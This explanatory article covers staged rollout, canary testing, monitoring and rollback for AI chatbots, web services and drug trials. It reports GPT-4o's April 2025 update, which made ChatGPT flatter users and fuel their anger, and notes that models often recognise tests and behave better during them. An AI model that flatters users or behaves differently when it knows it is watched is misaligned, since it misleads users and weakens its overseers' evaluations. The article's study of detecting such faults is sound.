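# Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback of AI chatbots

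## What does it mean to release a chatbot in stages?

A staged rollout releases a new version of a product to successively larger groups of people, with a decision at each step to continue, hold or reverse. Software companies have long worked this way, and companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, do something similar when they change the model that writes the replies. Switching everyone over at once is faster and avoids running two versions side by side. A staged rollout can limit the harm from a fault, because a fault that reaches one user in a hundred does less harm than one that reaches all of them, provided somebody notices it in time.

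Most of the difficulty lies in that condition. Many parts of a chatbot can go wrong, and when one does, the chatbot usually keeps producing fluent text.

### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot is built around a snapshot, a fixed, named version of the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produces. The operator adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Smaller models called classifiers label incoming and outgoing messages as harmful or harmless. Many chatbots also have a memory, which keeps facts about a user between conversations, and tools such as web search or code execution. Routing determines which of several models answers a given request.

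An operator can change any of these without changing the others. In June 2026 Anthropic launched two products on the same underlying model, with different safeguards: Claude Fable 5 for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request on a topic such as cybersecurity or biology, the system routes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. In early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. Later that month, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer could therefore have found the product noticeably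 different in July, although Anthropic had announced no change to the model itself.

A chatbot can change while its product name stays the same. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during its first year without renaming it. Memory can also change how a chatbot behaves. The same snapshot may treat someone who has used it for two years differently from a new user, and a test that starts with an empty memory will miss the difference. Tools have their own permissions, so an operator can release a model with code execution off and later turn it on for some users with a feature flag, a switch that works without installing new software.

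Even the snapshot does not fully fix behaviour, because the software that runs it also affects the output. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran one small open model in nine configurations on 500 prompts and checked whether its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) stayed the same. Processing a prompt in a batch of 50 instead of alone changed that token on 1.0% of prompts. Swapping one implementation of a core operation for a mathematically equivalent one, at low numerical precision, changed it on 8.0%. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. The changes occurred mostly on prompts where two tokens were almost equally likely. One model on one processor is limited evidence about large commercial systems. Still, changing only the serving software can slightly change how a chatbot behaves, so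 it also counts as a small release.

### One update, from training to everyone

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps and dates of a single update's release in unusual detail. OpenAI published them because the update, made to GPT-4o in April 2025, caused ChatGPT to flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger.

Training produced a candidate model that combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. The company then evaluated it offline, testing it on fixed sets of prompts before any user had access. These tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and separate safety evaluations could block a launch. Staff experts also talked to the model, a practice the company calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off.

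Many developers also give a new model to their own staff for real work, which is known as internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats this as a separate stage between research and outside release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused staff access to a model after limited use revealed failures its evaluations had missed.

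In a shadow test, which is a step closer to public release, the operator runs the new model on copies of real requests but doesn't show users the answers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar method that uses past conversations instead of live ones. OpenAI takes a recent conversation, removes the old model's reply, has the new model write another, and searches the new replies for bad behaviour. Test authors tend to pick hard or alarming prompts, whereas replayed conversations roughly match the mix in ordinary use, so the company can estimate how often a fault will occur as well as whether it can. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would give an estimate of about 15 or about 7. The worst errors were closer to tenfold.

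Another advantage of replay is that models are less likely to recognise it as a test. They often recognise other tests and may behave better during them. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, against 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of the tasks in some standard benchmarks. However, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Replay also cannot show whether the new replies please, mislead or upset users, because no user sees them until the model is released.

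Live exposure usually begins with a canary or an A/B test, which people often confuse. A canary sends a small share of live traffic to the new version to reveal faults. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's guide to running reliable services, defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment together with its evaluation. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares the results, usually to find out which is better. According to *Canary Release*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, engineers want a canary to finish in minutes or hours, while an A/B test can need days to reach statistical significance. Canaries for chatbots run longer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a changed prompt and watching it for 24 to 48 hours.

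The users who receive the new version at a given stage are a cohort. Telemetry is the data the operator automatically collects about the system and its use, such as response times, error rates, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and how much people use the product. OpenAI has also used models to search past conversations for drops in users' mood, which may indicate that a reply went wrong. OpenAI ran an A/B test of the April update on a small number of users. The telemetry looked good, and people seemed to like the new version. A small cohort will usually miss a rare harm, but the fault in this update was common, and the test still did not show it. OpenAI weighed the good telemetry against its experts' unease and launched the update.

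The rollout to all users began on Thursday 24 April and ended on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored the update for the next two days and decided on Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it started a rollback, which returned users to an earlier version and took around 24 hours. The update was released in stages, but OpenAI monitored the live product most closely after the last stage, when all users already had it.

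OpenAI's account doesn't mention a trigger, which is a condition set in advance that pauses or reverses a rollout. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that modify themselves, requires every canary to have an explicit stop condition and someone with explicit authority to stop it. It also bars changes to the candidate during the canary, because a changed candidate is no longer the one that passed the tests. Chatbot operators could easily break that rule by accident. If one team updates a classifier during another team's model canary, neither will know which change affected the metrics.

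### Why ordinary release methods fit chatbots badly

When an update breaks a shopping site, pages don't load or payments fail, and the servers count the errors. A model release rarely gives such a clean "working" or "broken" signal, said Brendan Burns, a Microsoft vice-president who helped create Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk at the engineering conference SREcon, Burns (2025) drew on the development of Microsoft's Azure Copilot. Any change to a model or a prompt may make some responses better and others worse, so Burns proposed measuring in aggregate, across many different inputs, to decide whether there is a regression to fix or roll back.

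Overall scores are necessary, but they can hide the damage one is looking for. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives a small example. Well-meant additions to a prompt moved three measures in different directions: whether the output kept to a strict data format, whether it followed content and citation rules when working from retrieved documents, and whether it followed instructions. An average of the three could easily look flat. Wu and Xu found the same problem with serving software, where overall scores barely moved while answers flipped on the near-tied prompts. They propose separate limits for different slices of traffic, such as long prompts or medical ones, with an action attached to each limit. That seems right, though someone still has to work out which slices to check.

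Developers can't test everything users will type into a chatbot. Unlike a date field on a form, a chatbot accepts any sentence in any language, after any earlier conversation, so a list of test prompts covers only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Tests can also miss known risks. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before its April 2025 update, yet none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. Changes to a model can also interact. By the company's early assessment, each change in that update had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

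*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that research on canary releases deals with software judged by engagement or system metrics, and that little formal work examines whether it applies to models whose inputs shift. People ask chatbots different questions depending on the school term and the news. Running the old and new versions at the same time removes part of this problem, because both face the same mix of questions, but a conclusion reached one week may not hold the next.

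### Limiting access to learn, and limiting access to protect

A company may limit a model's first release because it does not yet know how the model behaves, or because it knows the model can do something dangerous. Both reasons lead to a small initial group of users, but they call for different people in that group. Announcements tend not to distinguish clearly between the two reasons.

If a company stages a release to learn how its chatbot performs, it wants early users who resemble its eventual users, including careless and unhappy ones, and it should widen access as evidence comes in. If the aim is to prevent harm, it wants users it has vetted, a practice called trusted access. A month without incidents among those users doesn't justify admitting everyone else, though better safeguards might. Anthropic followed this logic with its Mythos-class models. From April 2026 it gave the first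 one only to cyberdefenders and providers of critical software infrastructure, and it opened the class to the public in June once it judged its new classifiers strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, and that OpenAI likewise reserved unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers and partners. In September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model in the company's "Critical" category for cybersecurity for the first time, which obliges the company to apply stronger safeguards.

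A company can choose early users because it trusts them or because they represent the public, but a group chosen for one purpose serves the other poorly. Testing with security engineers shows how a model handles security work, but very little about how it talks to a lonely sixteen-year-old. A random 1% of a hundred million users is a million people, and nobody has checked who they are. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, outlines a sequence meant to serve both purposes: research partners under strict monitoring, then verified commercial customers, then academics with credentials, and finally the public. Each stage is supposed to supply data for the next. But the early groups are all selected for trust, so the company first sees ordinary use when it releases the model to everyone.

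Companies' written safety policies mostly aim to protect against harm. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found measures against the misuse of dangerous capabilities in all of them. Its list of nine common elements does not include releasing a model gradually to learn how it behaves.

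Some staging has a different purpose from these two. Anthropic also added Fable 5 to its subscription plans in stages because it expected more demand than its computers could meet.

### GPT-2 and the release of weights in steps

In 2019 OpenAI used the phrase "staged release" differently, to mean publishing versions of a model in order of size. The company feared that people would use GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, for fake news, impersonation and spam. It had trained four versions and published the smallest first: 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps left time to analyse risks and to apply findings from the smaller models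 to the larger ones. Four research organisations worked with OpenAI on these questions under partnership agreements.

Some of that learning informed OpenAI's release decisions. A survey by Cornell researchers gave the three larger models credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to publish the largest. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. It is impossible to tell whether the staging contributed to this, since there was no comparison case and GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. The delay was also becoming less protective, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

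Each stage of GPT-2's release made a new, stronger model available to everyone, whereas the staged rollout of a hosted chatbot, which runs on the company's own servers, gives more people access to the same model. A company that publishes weights can delay the next size, but it cannot recall the last one, and it gets no telemetry from copies running on other people's machines, so OpenAI had to watch public forums for signs of abuse. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) noted that a developer that hosts its model can track activity, limit how fast people use it and revoke access, whereas people who download a model can weaken or disable its safety controls. The developer keeps those powers only while the weights stay private. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked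 after 12 days.

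## How do software companies release changes in steps?

A company that runs software on its own servers can change it many times a day without asking users to install anything. Cloudflare (2026), which carries and protects the traffic of many websites, started more than 50 deployments of a single system within one week. Engineers cannot supervise that many releases by hand, so they automate them. In this practice, called continuous delivery, engineers make small changes, and an automated pipeline builds the software, tests it and puts it on the servers. Google recommends small changes partly because engineers can reverse them easily. In Google's experience, new software and new settings trigger most incidents, so releases need the closest monitoring.

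### From the first users to everyone

Feature flags let programmers install code before anyone sees it. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber in which each new feature has its own flag, so engineers can roll back one feature without changing the others.

Many companies also sort their users into deployment rings, groups that receive each update in a fixed order. Microsoft sends monthly updates of Defender, its antivirus software, first to subscribers of a beta channel and then to subscribers of a preview channel. It then releases them to 10% of everyone else and raises that share to 100%. Cloudflare starts with its own employees, then moves to non-paying customers and finally to paying customers. The order matters because a fault does less harm in the early rings. But beta testers and employees differ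 from other users, so comparing rings can give misleading results.

Engineers can compare a canary with the old version more cleanly if they also run a control group, which stays on the old version during the same hours. Suppose a canary receives 5% of traffic and fails 20% of its requests. It adds 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or one percentage point, to the overall error rate. Someone watching only the total could mistake that for ordinary noise. Splitting the errors by version would show a 20% error rate in the canary and almost no errors in the control group.

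Comparing the new version with last week's figures is riskier than comparing it with a control running at the same time. Google gives the example of a Monday release, which engineers would be judging against weekend behaviour. A short canary reduces this problem, but only a simultaneous control removes it. *Canary Analysis* (2018) describes Google's automated service for checking whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control. However, both could be unhealthy. If they share a database, for instance, a bad canary can slow down the control too, so Google recommends using absolute limits alongside the comparison.

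Google advises engineers to use perhaps a dozen measures at most, and to prefer those that track problems users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without harming users, and engineers who get too many false alarms start to ignore the canary's alerts. Engineers should look for crashes and other obvious faults in a small first stage, and can add subtler measures that need more data in larger stages.

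Rollback can also be automatic. At Cloudflare, each team must define in advance which measurements count as success or failure, how the rollout will proceed and what to do if it goes wrong. If a step fails, the system starts the rollback by itself and can alert the team. The engineers choose these triggers before anyone has an interest in explaining away a bad result.

### Error budgets

Engineers still have to decide how much failure to accept. Google's *Embracing Risk* proposes an error budget, which is 100% minus the service's reliability target. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% may fail 250 of them. Companies judge product developers by how fast they ship and reliability engineers by how rarely the service fails, so the two groups disagree about releases. The budget settles the disagreement by letting developers keep releasing while some of it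 remains. Once it is used up, according to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, the team freezes all changes except urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the errors.

A canary release limits the damage a faulty version can do before the fault is found. For example, a service with a 99.9% success target over a 30-day month has an error budget of 0.1% of that month's requests. Assuming steady traffic and no other errors, a version that fails 20% of requests would use up the budget in 3.6 hours if it received all the traffic, but would take three days as a 5% canary. Each hour of exposure would use 28% of the budget in the first case and 1.4% in the second, so the canary would cause one-twentieth of the failures even if the fault took just as long to find.

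A budget of failed requests is only advisory unless the reliability team has the authority to stop launches, as Google notes. It also counts all failures equally. Google contrasts a contacts app that sometimes fails to load profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Engineers can fix the first problem while the app runs, but the second justifies taking the service down at once, however much budget remains.

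### Why frequent checks raise false alarms

A 20% failure rate is obvious within minutes, but a change that makes 2% fewer people complete an order is much harder to detect, because any two groups of users differ somewhat by chance. Companies usually deal with this by running a statistical test at the 5% level, which wrongly shows a difference in 5% of cases where the versions are identical. That error rate holds only if they check the data once, at a point planned in advance.

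Engineers running a rollout want to look constantly, and to stop as soon as something seems wrong. Each look is another opportunity for chance to produce an alarm. With five evenly spaced looks at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. Five unrelated tests would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%; the real figure is lower because each look includes the data from earlier ones. Hourly checks for a week make 168 looks. (Drug trials face the same problem and handle it with stopping rules.)

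Zhao, Liu and Deb use a sequential test, which stays valid however often someone checks the results. At each check, the test divides the probability of the data if the versions differ, averaged over a range of possible differences, by the probability of the data if the versions are the same. The alarm goes off when this ratio reaches 20. If the versions are the same, the ratio's expected value is 1 at every check, and a theorem of probability limits the chance that such a ratio ever reaches 20 to at most one in 20. The chance of a false alarm therefore stays within the 5% the engineers wanted for the whole rollout.

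One can also write the rule as a margin around zero. The alarm goes off when the measured difference is larger than

√[ (V(V + τ) / τ) × (2 ln(1/α) + ln((V + τ) / V)) ]

where V is the variance of the measured difference, which shrinks as data arrive, τ is the variance of the differences that engineers consider plausible, and α is the permitted false-alarm rate, here 0.05. Whatever value they choose for τ, the margin is at least about three standard errors (a standard error is √V). A single planned test needs only 1.96. The freedom to look at any time therefore has a price, since a small fault needs more data before it sets off the alarm.

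The mathematics also assumes that observations are independent, but one person may open an app ten times in a day. In Uber's data, this dependence pushed the false alarm rate above 5%. Zhao, Liu and Deb corrected for it by dividing users into ten random groups and measuring how much the result changed when they left out each group in turn. With this correction, the rate stayed below 5% over a week of hourly checks.

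In one example rollout, the share of users with the new feature rises from 1% to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%, one step a day. Until the last step, a control group of equal size keeps the old version, and the analysis compares only these two groups. If the groups were unequal and the new version's share rose on a day when everybody ordered more, totals pooled across days would make the new version look better than it is.

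Too few people may have used the feature for a fault to trigger the alarm, so companies need a second rule for when to widen the rollout. The simplest is to widen it on a fixed schedule. Another is to expose as many users as the test needs to detect a fault of a chosen size. A third is to estimate how many orders the company could lose to a fault and keep the chance of exceeding a set loss below a limit, such as 10%.

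In tests on real Uber data, all three rules detected an artificial difference averaging 5% in at least 97% of trials. Even with hourly monitoring, the slower of the two calendar schedules took 58 hours on average to detect it, by which time the rollout would have reached its 20% stage. The loss-based rule took 44 hours. The loss-based rule and the slower calendar each exceeded the permitted loss in 12% of trials, and the faster calendar exceeded it in 22%. Zhao, Liu and Deb recommend that teams begin with the calendar, which they consider safe enough for most purposes.

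### Two changes that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, part of which runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company released the program's code first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released detection rules by a faster route to keep up with attackers. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) classes these rules as configuration data, not code.

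At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required its program to read a 21st input value. The program supplied only 20, so it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch had existed since February. Neither the tests nor several earlier updates had exposed it, because they all used a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never had to read the value. An automatic validator also checked the new rule, but it was designed on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values.

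CrowdStrike reversed the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, many of them in organisations that run critical services. The reversal protected computers that had not yet received the file. Those that had crashed had to be repaired, at first manually, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of the installations to come back online. A canary would very probably have caught this fault, because computers crashed as soon as Windows next sent the program a certain kind of routine notification.

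CrowdStrike has since released its rules first to a canary and then to successive rings, waiting at each ring to collect telemetry. Customers can now choose when and where to accept them. Microsoft requires security vendors in its partner programme to release updates gradually, in rings, and monitor the effects (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). CrowdStrike reported that it met the new requirements.

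Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 happened in a similar way. Engineers changed the permissions on a database, and a query written for the old permissions began to return duplicate rows. Those rows went into a file used by a model that classifies website visitors as humans or bots. The file more than doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit of 200 entries, and the software that routed traffic failed. Cloudflare's systems generated this file every few minutes and sent it to the entire network at once.

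The engineers were introducing the database change gradually, which made the diagnosis harder. Every five minutes the query ran on either an updated or an old part of the database, so the network received either a good file or a bad one and kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare (2025) says its staff at first suspected an attack. Errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. By 14:30 engineers had installed an earlier version of the file and most traffic was flowing. All services were back to normal at 17:06. Introducing the database change gradually had not helped, because the resulting file went to the whole network at once.

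On 5 December another instant configuration change, meant to protect customers from a newly found vulnerability, cut off 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare concluded that it had applied none of the caution to settings that it applied to software. Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, published in May 2026, announced that the reforms were finished. Most configuration changes now spread gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback. If the bot-detection system receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last good one, or lets the traffic through if it has none. Cloudflare estimates that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. In January 2026, while the work was still under way, another configuration error leaked internet routes from a router in Miami, according to Cloudflare's *Post Mortem* page.

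Both companies released code in careful stages but skipped those stages for something they regarded as data, because speed was useful against attackers. Chatbot operators have similar exceptions. A system prompt or a classifier's threshold is a setting that an operator can change for everyone within minutes, often in an emergency. OpenAI made such a change when it edited its system prompt late at night during the sycophancy episode of April 2025.

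### Do these practices reduce failures?

The two outages show what can happen when companies release changes without stages. We can't use them to estimate how many failures stages prevent, because companies seldom publish reports about faults they catch in a canary release.

Companies that use canaries report benefits. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen credit canaries with significant reliability improvements at CloudKitchens, which uses them for more than 80% of its service releases. This is weak evidence because Dauginis and Chen are describing a system they built, and a company that adopts canaries is likely to improve its testing and monitoring in the same period, which could also make its services more reliable.

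The best-known broader source is DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys software teams every year. Surveys can show that teams with certain habits report better results, but they can't easily separate the effect of canaries from everything else that well-run teams do. Recent editions also focus on AI use rather than staged releases. DORA (2025) renamed its annual report *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, and its lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the improvements associated with AI use were relative, measured in standard deviations, and not huge. Such figures can't be converted into a number of outages avoided by releasing in stages.

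In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot arm six rounds of upgrades, some of them deliberately unsafe. When upgrades went live directly, the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. With compatibility checks, isolated tests, shadow runs and monitored activation, the rate stayed at zero, but the robot completed slightly fewer of its tasks (67.4% instead of 72.9%). Shadow runs revealed 40% of the regressions that isolated tests had missed, and rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases where behaviour drifted after activation. The researchers designed both the faults and the checks, so the zero rate is weaker evidence than it appears. The shadow-run result is more informative for chatbots, because offline evaluation of chatbots misses the same kinds of faults.

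The case for staging therefore rests mostly on arithmetic and engineering experience. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it assumes that engineers can detect a fault while few users have the new version. How often this is possible depends on the product and has to be measured.

### What carries over to chatbots

These release methods transfer well to chatbots. An operator can route a share of users to a new model, switch its tools on and off with flags, and keep a random control group on the old version. But the operator should assign whole users to a version rather than single messages. Google warns that a canary's response can change a client's next request, which may then go to the control. This happens constantly in a chat, because each reply shapes what the user writes next. Messages from one conversation also depend on each other, like repeated sessions in Uber's app, so a test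 that treats them as independent will raise too many alarms.

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollout of this sort at Airbnb, whose customer-support assistant handles millions of conversations a month in 11 languages. The old assistant used one large model both to decide what to do and to write the reply. In the new one, called Dynamic Response, a large model decides what to do, such as offer a refund procedure or call in a human, and a smaller model writes the reply.

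Airbnb began with a shadow test, after setting its conditions for launch. It required at most 1% bad responses, at least 90% correct ones, and nine in ten replies within 10 seconds, and it set three limits on how well the assistant used its sources and chose its actions. Then 28 annotators reviewed 1,173 conversations. One development version passed the tests for correctness and fidelity to sources but failed an internal risk check, and Airbnb did not advance it. Airbnb started the live rollout with a low-traffic canary that could fall back to the old system immediately, then expanded by region and language. Because it logged each component separately, it could roll back one without the others.

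An A/B test at the 5% stage compared 1,346 users of the new system with 1,328 users of the old. The share of replies that offered to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. This could have been an improvement, or the assistant could have been failing people who needed a human, so the team also counted actual transfers to human staff. These barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. The share of problems solved without a human rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to +12, so the test was too small to show whether the new system solved more problems.

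Servers can measure response time exactly using almost no resources. To measure correctness, Airbnb needed other models as judges, and it first had to check their judgments against experts' labels. In the shadow test, the score for style and tone fell from 76.2 to 68.5 and repetition increased, but neither was a condition for launch and the rollout went ahead. Zhao, Wang and colleagues regard both as faults to fix in the smaller model.

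Airbnb's assistant also works in favourable conditions, because the company's policies supply a right answer to many questions and human staff can take over. A general chatbot may give bad advice to someone who asks whether to leave a marriage or stop a medicine. If the reply is fast and fluent, the system counts the request as successful, and the person may act on the advice weeks later without telling the operator.

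## How are new drugs tested and watched in steps?

A patient who takes a harmful pill may fall ill months later and never connect the illness to the pill. Drug regulators have dealt with delayed and unreported harm for decades. They let a new drug reach more people only in stages, and they keep monitoring it after approval.

### From the first volunteers to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new drug on cells and animals. In the United States, it then submits its plan for human trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to review it and can delay or stop the research with an order called a clinical hold. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, gives typical figures for each phase of these trials.

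| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100, usually healthy | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for benefit and side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | Show whether the drug works, and find less common side effects | About 25–30% |
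| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | Study safety in wider use | – |

Multiplying the shares in the last column suggests that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. A company must normally have adequate data from two large controlled trials before it applies for approval. In these trials, some patients receive a placebo or an existing treatment for comparison.

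Researchers raise the dose during phase 1, and later increase the number of patients and the length of treatment. Most chatbot rollouts increase only the number of users, since each new user gets the whole product at once and can use it for hours on the first day.

Most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow each patient for six months or less, according to the medical news site MDedge. (A trial can still run for years, because patients join at different times.) Rare or slow-developing harms may therefore appear only after approval, when doctors prescribe the drug widely.

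### Why volunteers no longer get a first dose together

TeGenero developed TGN1412, an antibody designed to activate the immune system's T cells, in the hope of treating autoimmune diseases and a blood cancer. On 13 March 2006 a contractor gave it to humans for the first time, in a private unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. The dose was 1/500 of one that monkeys had tolerated.

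The infusions were scheduled 10 minutes apart, so the eighth was due 70 minutes after the first. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), the hospital doctors who took over the men's care, reported in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. The sixth infusion was therefore already due by the time the first man could have reported a headache. According to Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, staff infused the last volunteer even though the first was already showing symptoms. Within 16 hours, all six men who had received the drug were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All survived, two of them after prolonged intensive organ support.

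If the staff had given the drug to one man and waited two hours, it would have injured one person instead of six. Attarwala writes that Britain's medicines regulator nevertheless found no flaw in the trial procedure and blamed an unexpected biological effect. The approved plan had allowed the short intervals between doses. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reported that an expert group led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, then recommended that trials of this type give the first dose to one person and wait long enough for a reaction to develop before dosing anyone else.

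The European Medicines Agency (EMA) now expects sentinel dosing in every cohort. Its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* allows a team to start by giving one person the drug and another a placebo. The team must then wait and review the data before treating the rest of the cohort, and it must review the whole cohort's data before giving the next cohort a higher dose. The trial's written plan sets the starting dose, the largest permitted increase and the maximum exposure in advance.

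The plan must also contain stopping rules. In healthy volunteers, dosing should stop after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after severe but non-serious reactions in two people in the same cohort. A team may not repeat a dose that triggered such a rule. The plan can allow the team extra time to review unexpected data, but shortening the review always requires a formal amendment. The stricter rule for shortening seems wise, because a company that is behind schedule will rarely ask for a longer review.

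The lesson of the TGN1412 drug trial applies to any staged release, because a gap between stages protects people only if it lasts longer than a fault takes to appear. OpenAI took about two days to release its sycophantic April 2025 update to everyone, and another two to decide that the behaviour was unacceptable.

Some harms take longer to appear than any practical waiting period. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, an antiviral drug for hepatitis B. A pilot study gave it to 43 patients for two or four weeks and at first seemed to show no liver damage. In the 13th week of a longer trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients fell ill afterwards. Five died, and two survived only because they received liver transplants. Stopping the drug did not reverse the damage, which had built up in the patients' cells before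 anyone could see it.

### Who looks at the results during a trial

In a large trial, neither the patients nor their doctors usually know who is receiving the new drug, because that knowledge could affect how they report symptoms. Someone still has to notice if one group is dying faster, so sponsors often appoint an independent data monitoring committee, typically several doctors and a statistician with no stake in the result. At planned intervals the committee sees the data separated by treatment group, and it can advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. Its statistical limits account for these repeated checks, as Uber's sequential tests do.

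The committee can review alarming results without telling the people who run the trial, who might otherwise start treating patients differently. It also means that people who have spent years on the drug aren't the first to judge a bad result. But the committee normally only advises, and the sponsor decides. First-in-human trials are often too small and quick for a full committee, so EMA asks sponsors to consider adding outside experts to the group that reviews safety. That group must write down its conclusions before the trial moves on.

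### Reports from doctors and patients

Once a drug is on sale, regulators depend heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send in when they suspect a medicine has caused harm. Britain's Yellow Card scheme has collected them since 1964. In the United States, the FDA moved its drug reports to a new system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, on 11 March 2026, and plans to use it for vaccines, devices, food and cosmetics as well. These reports and the studies that follow them are part of pharmacovigilance, the detection and assessment of harms from medicines already in use.

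Spontaneous reporting is cheap and covers everyone who takes a drug, including people whom trials leave out. Its main weakness is that most harm goes unreported. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* cites a review of 37 studies by Hazell and Shakir, in which a median of 94% of all adverse reactions and 95% of serious ones went unreported. Doctors may not suspect the drug, or may think the reaction is too well known to report.

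Reporting rates also vary too much for a simple correction for unreported cases. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. There were 674 cases over six years, and doctors reported 4% of them to the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions caused by drugs.

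A second weakness is that the database doesn't record how many people took the drug without harm. Twelve reports of liver injury would be alarming among 10,000 users and perhaps unremarkable among 10 million. Regulators partly get around this with disproportionality analysis, in which they check whether liver injury makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about others.

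Suppose a database contains these invented numbers:

| | Liver injury | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = (12 / 400) ÷ (1,000 / 100,000) = 3% ÷ 1% = 3

Liver injury makes up three times as large a share of reports about the new drug as of reports about other drugs, so its proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 3. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) sets three criteria for a signal: at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce. Here it is about 16, so the combination of drug and liver injury counts as a signal and somebody should investigate it.

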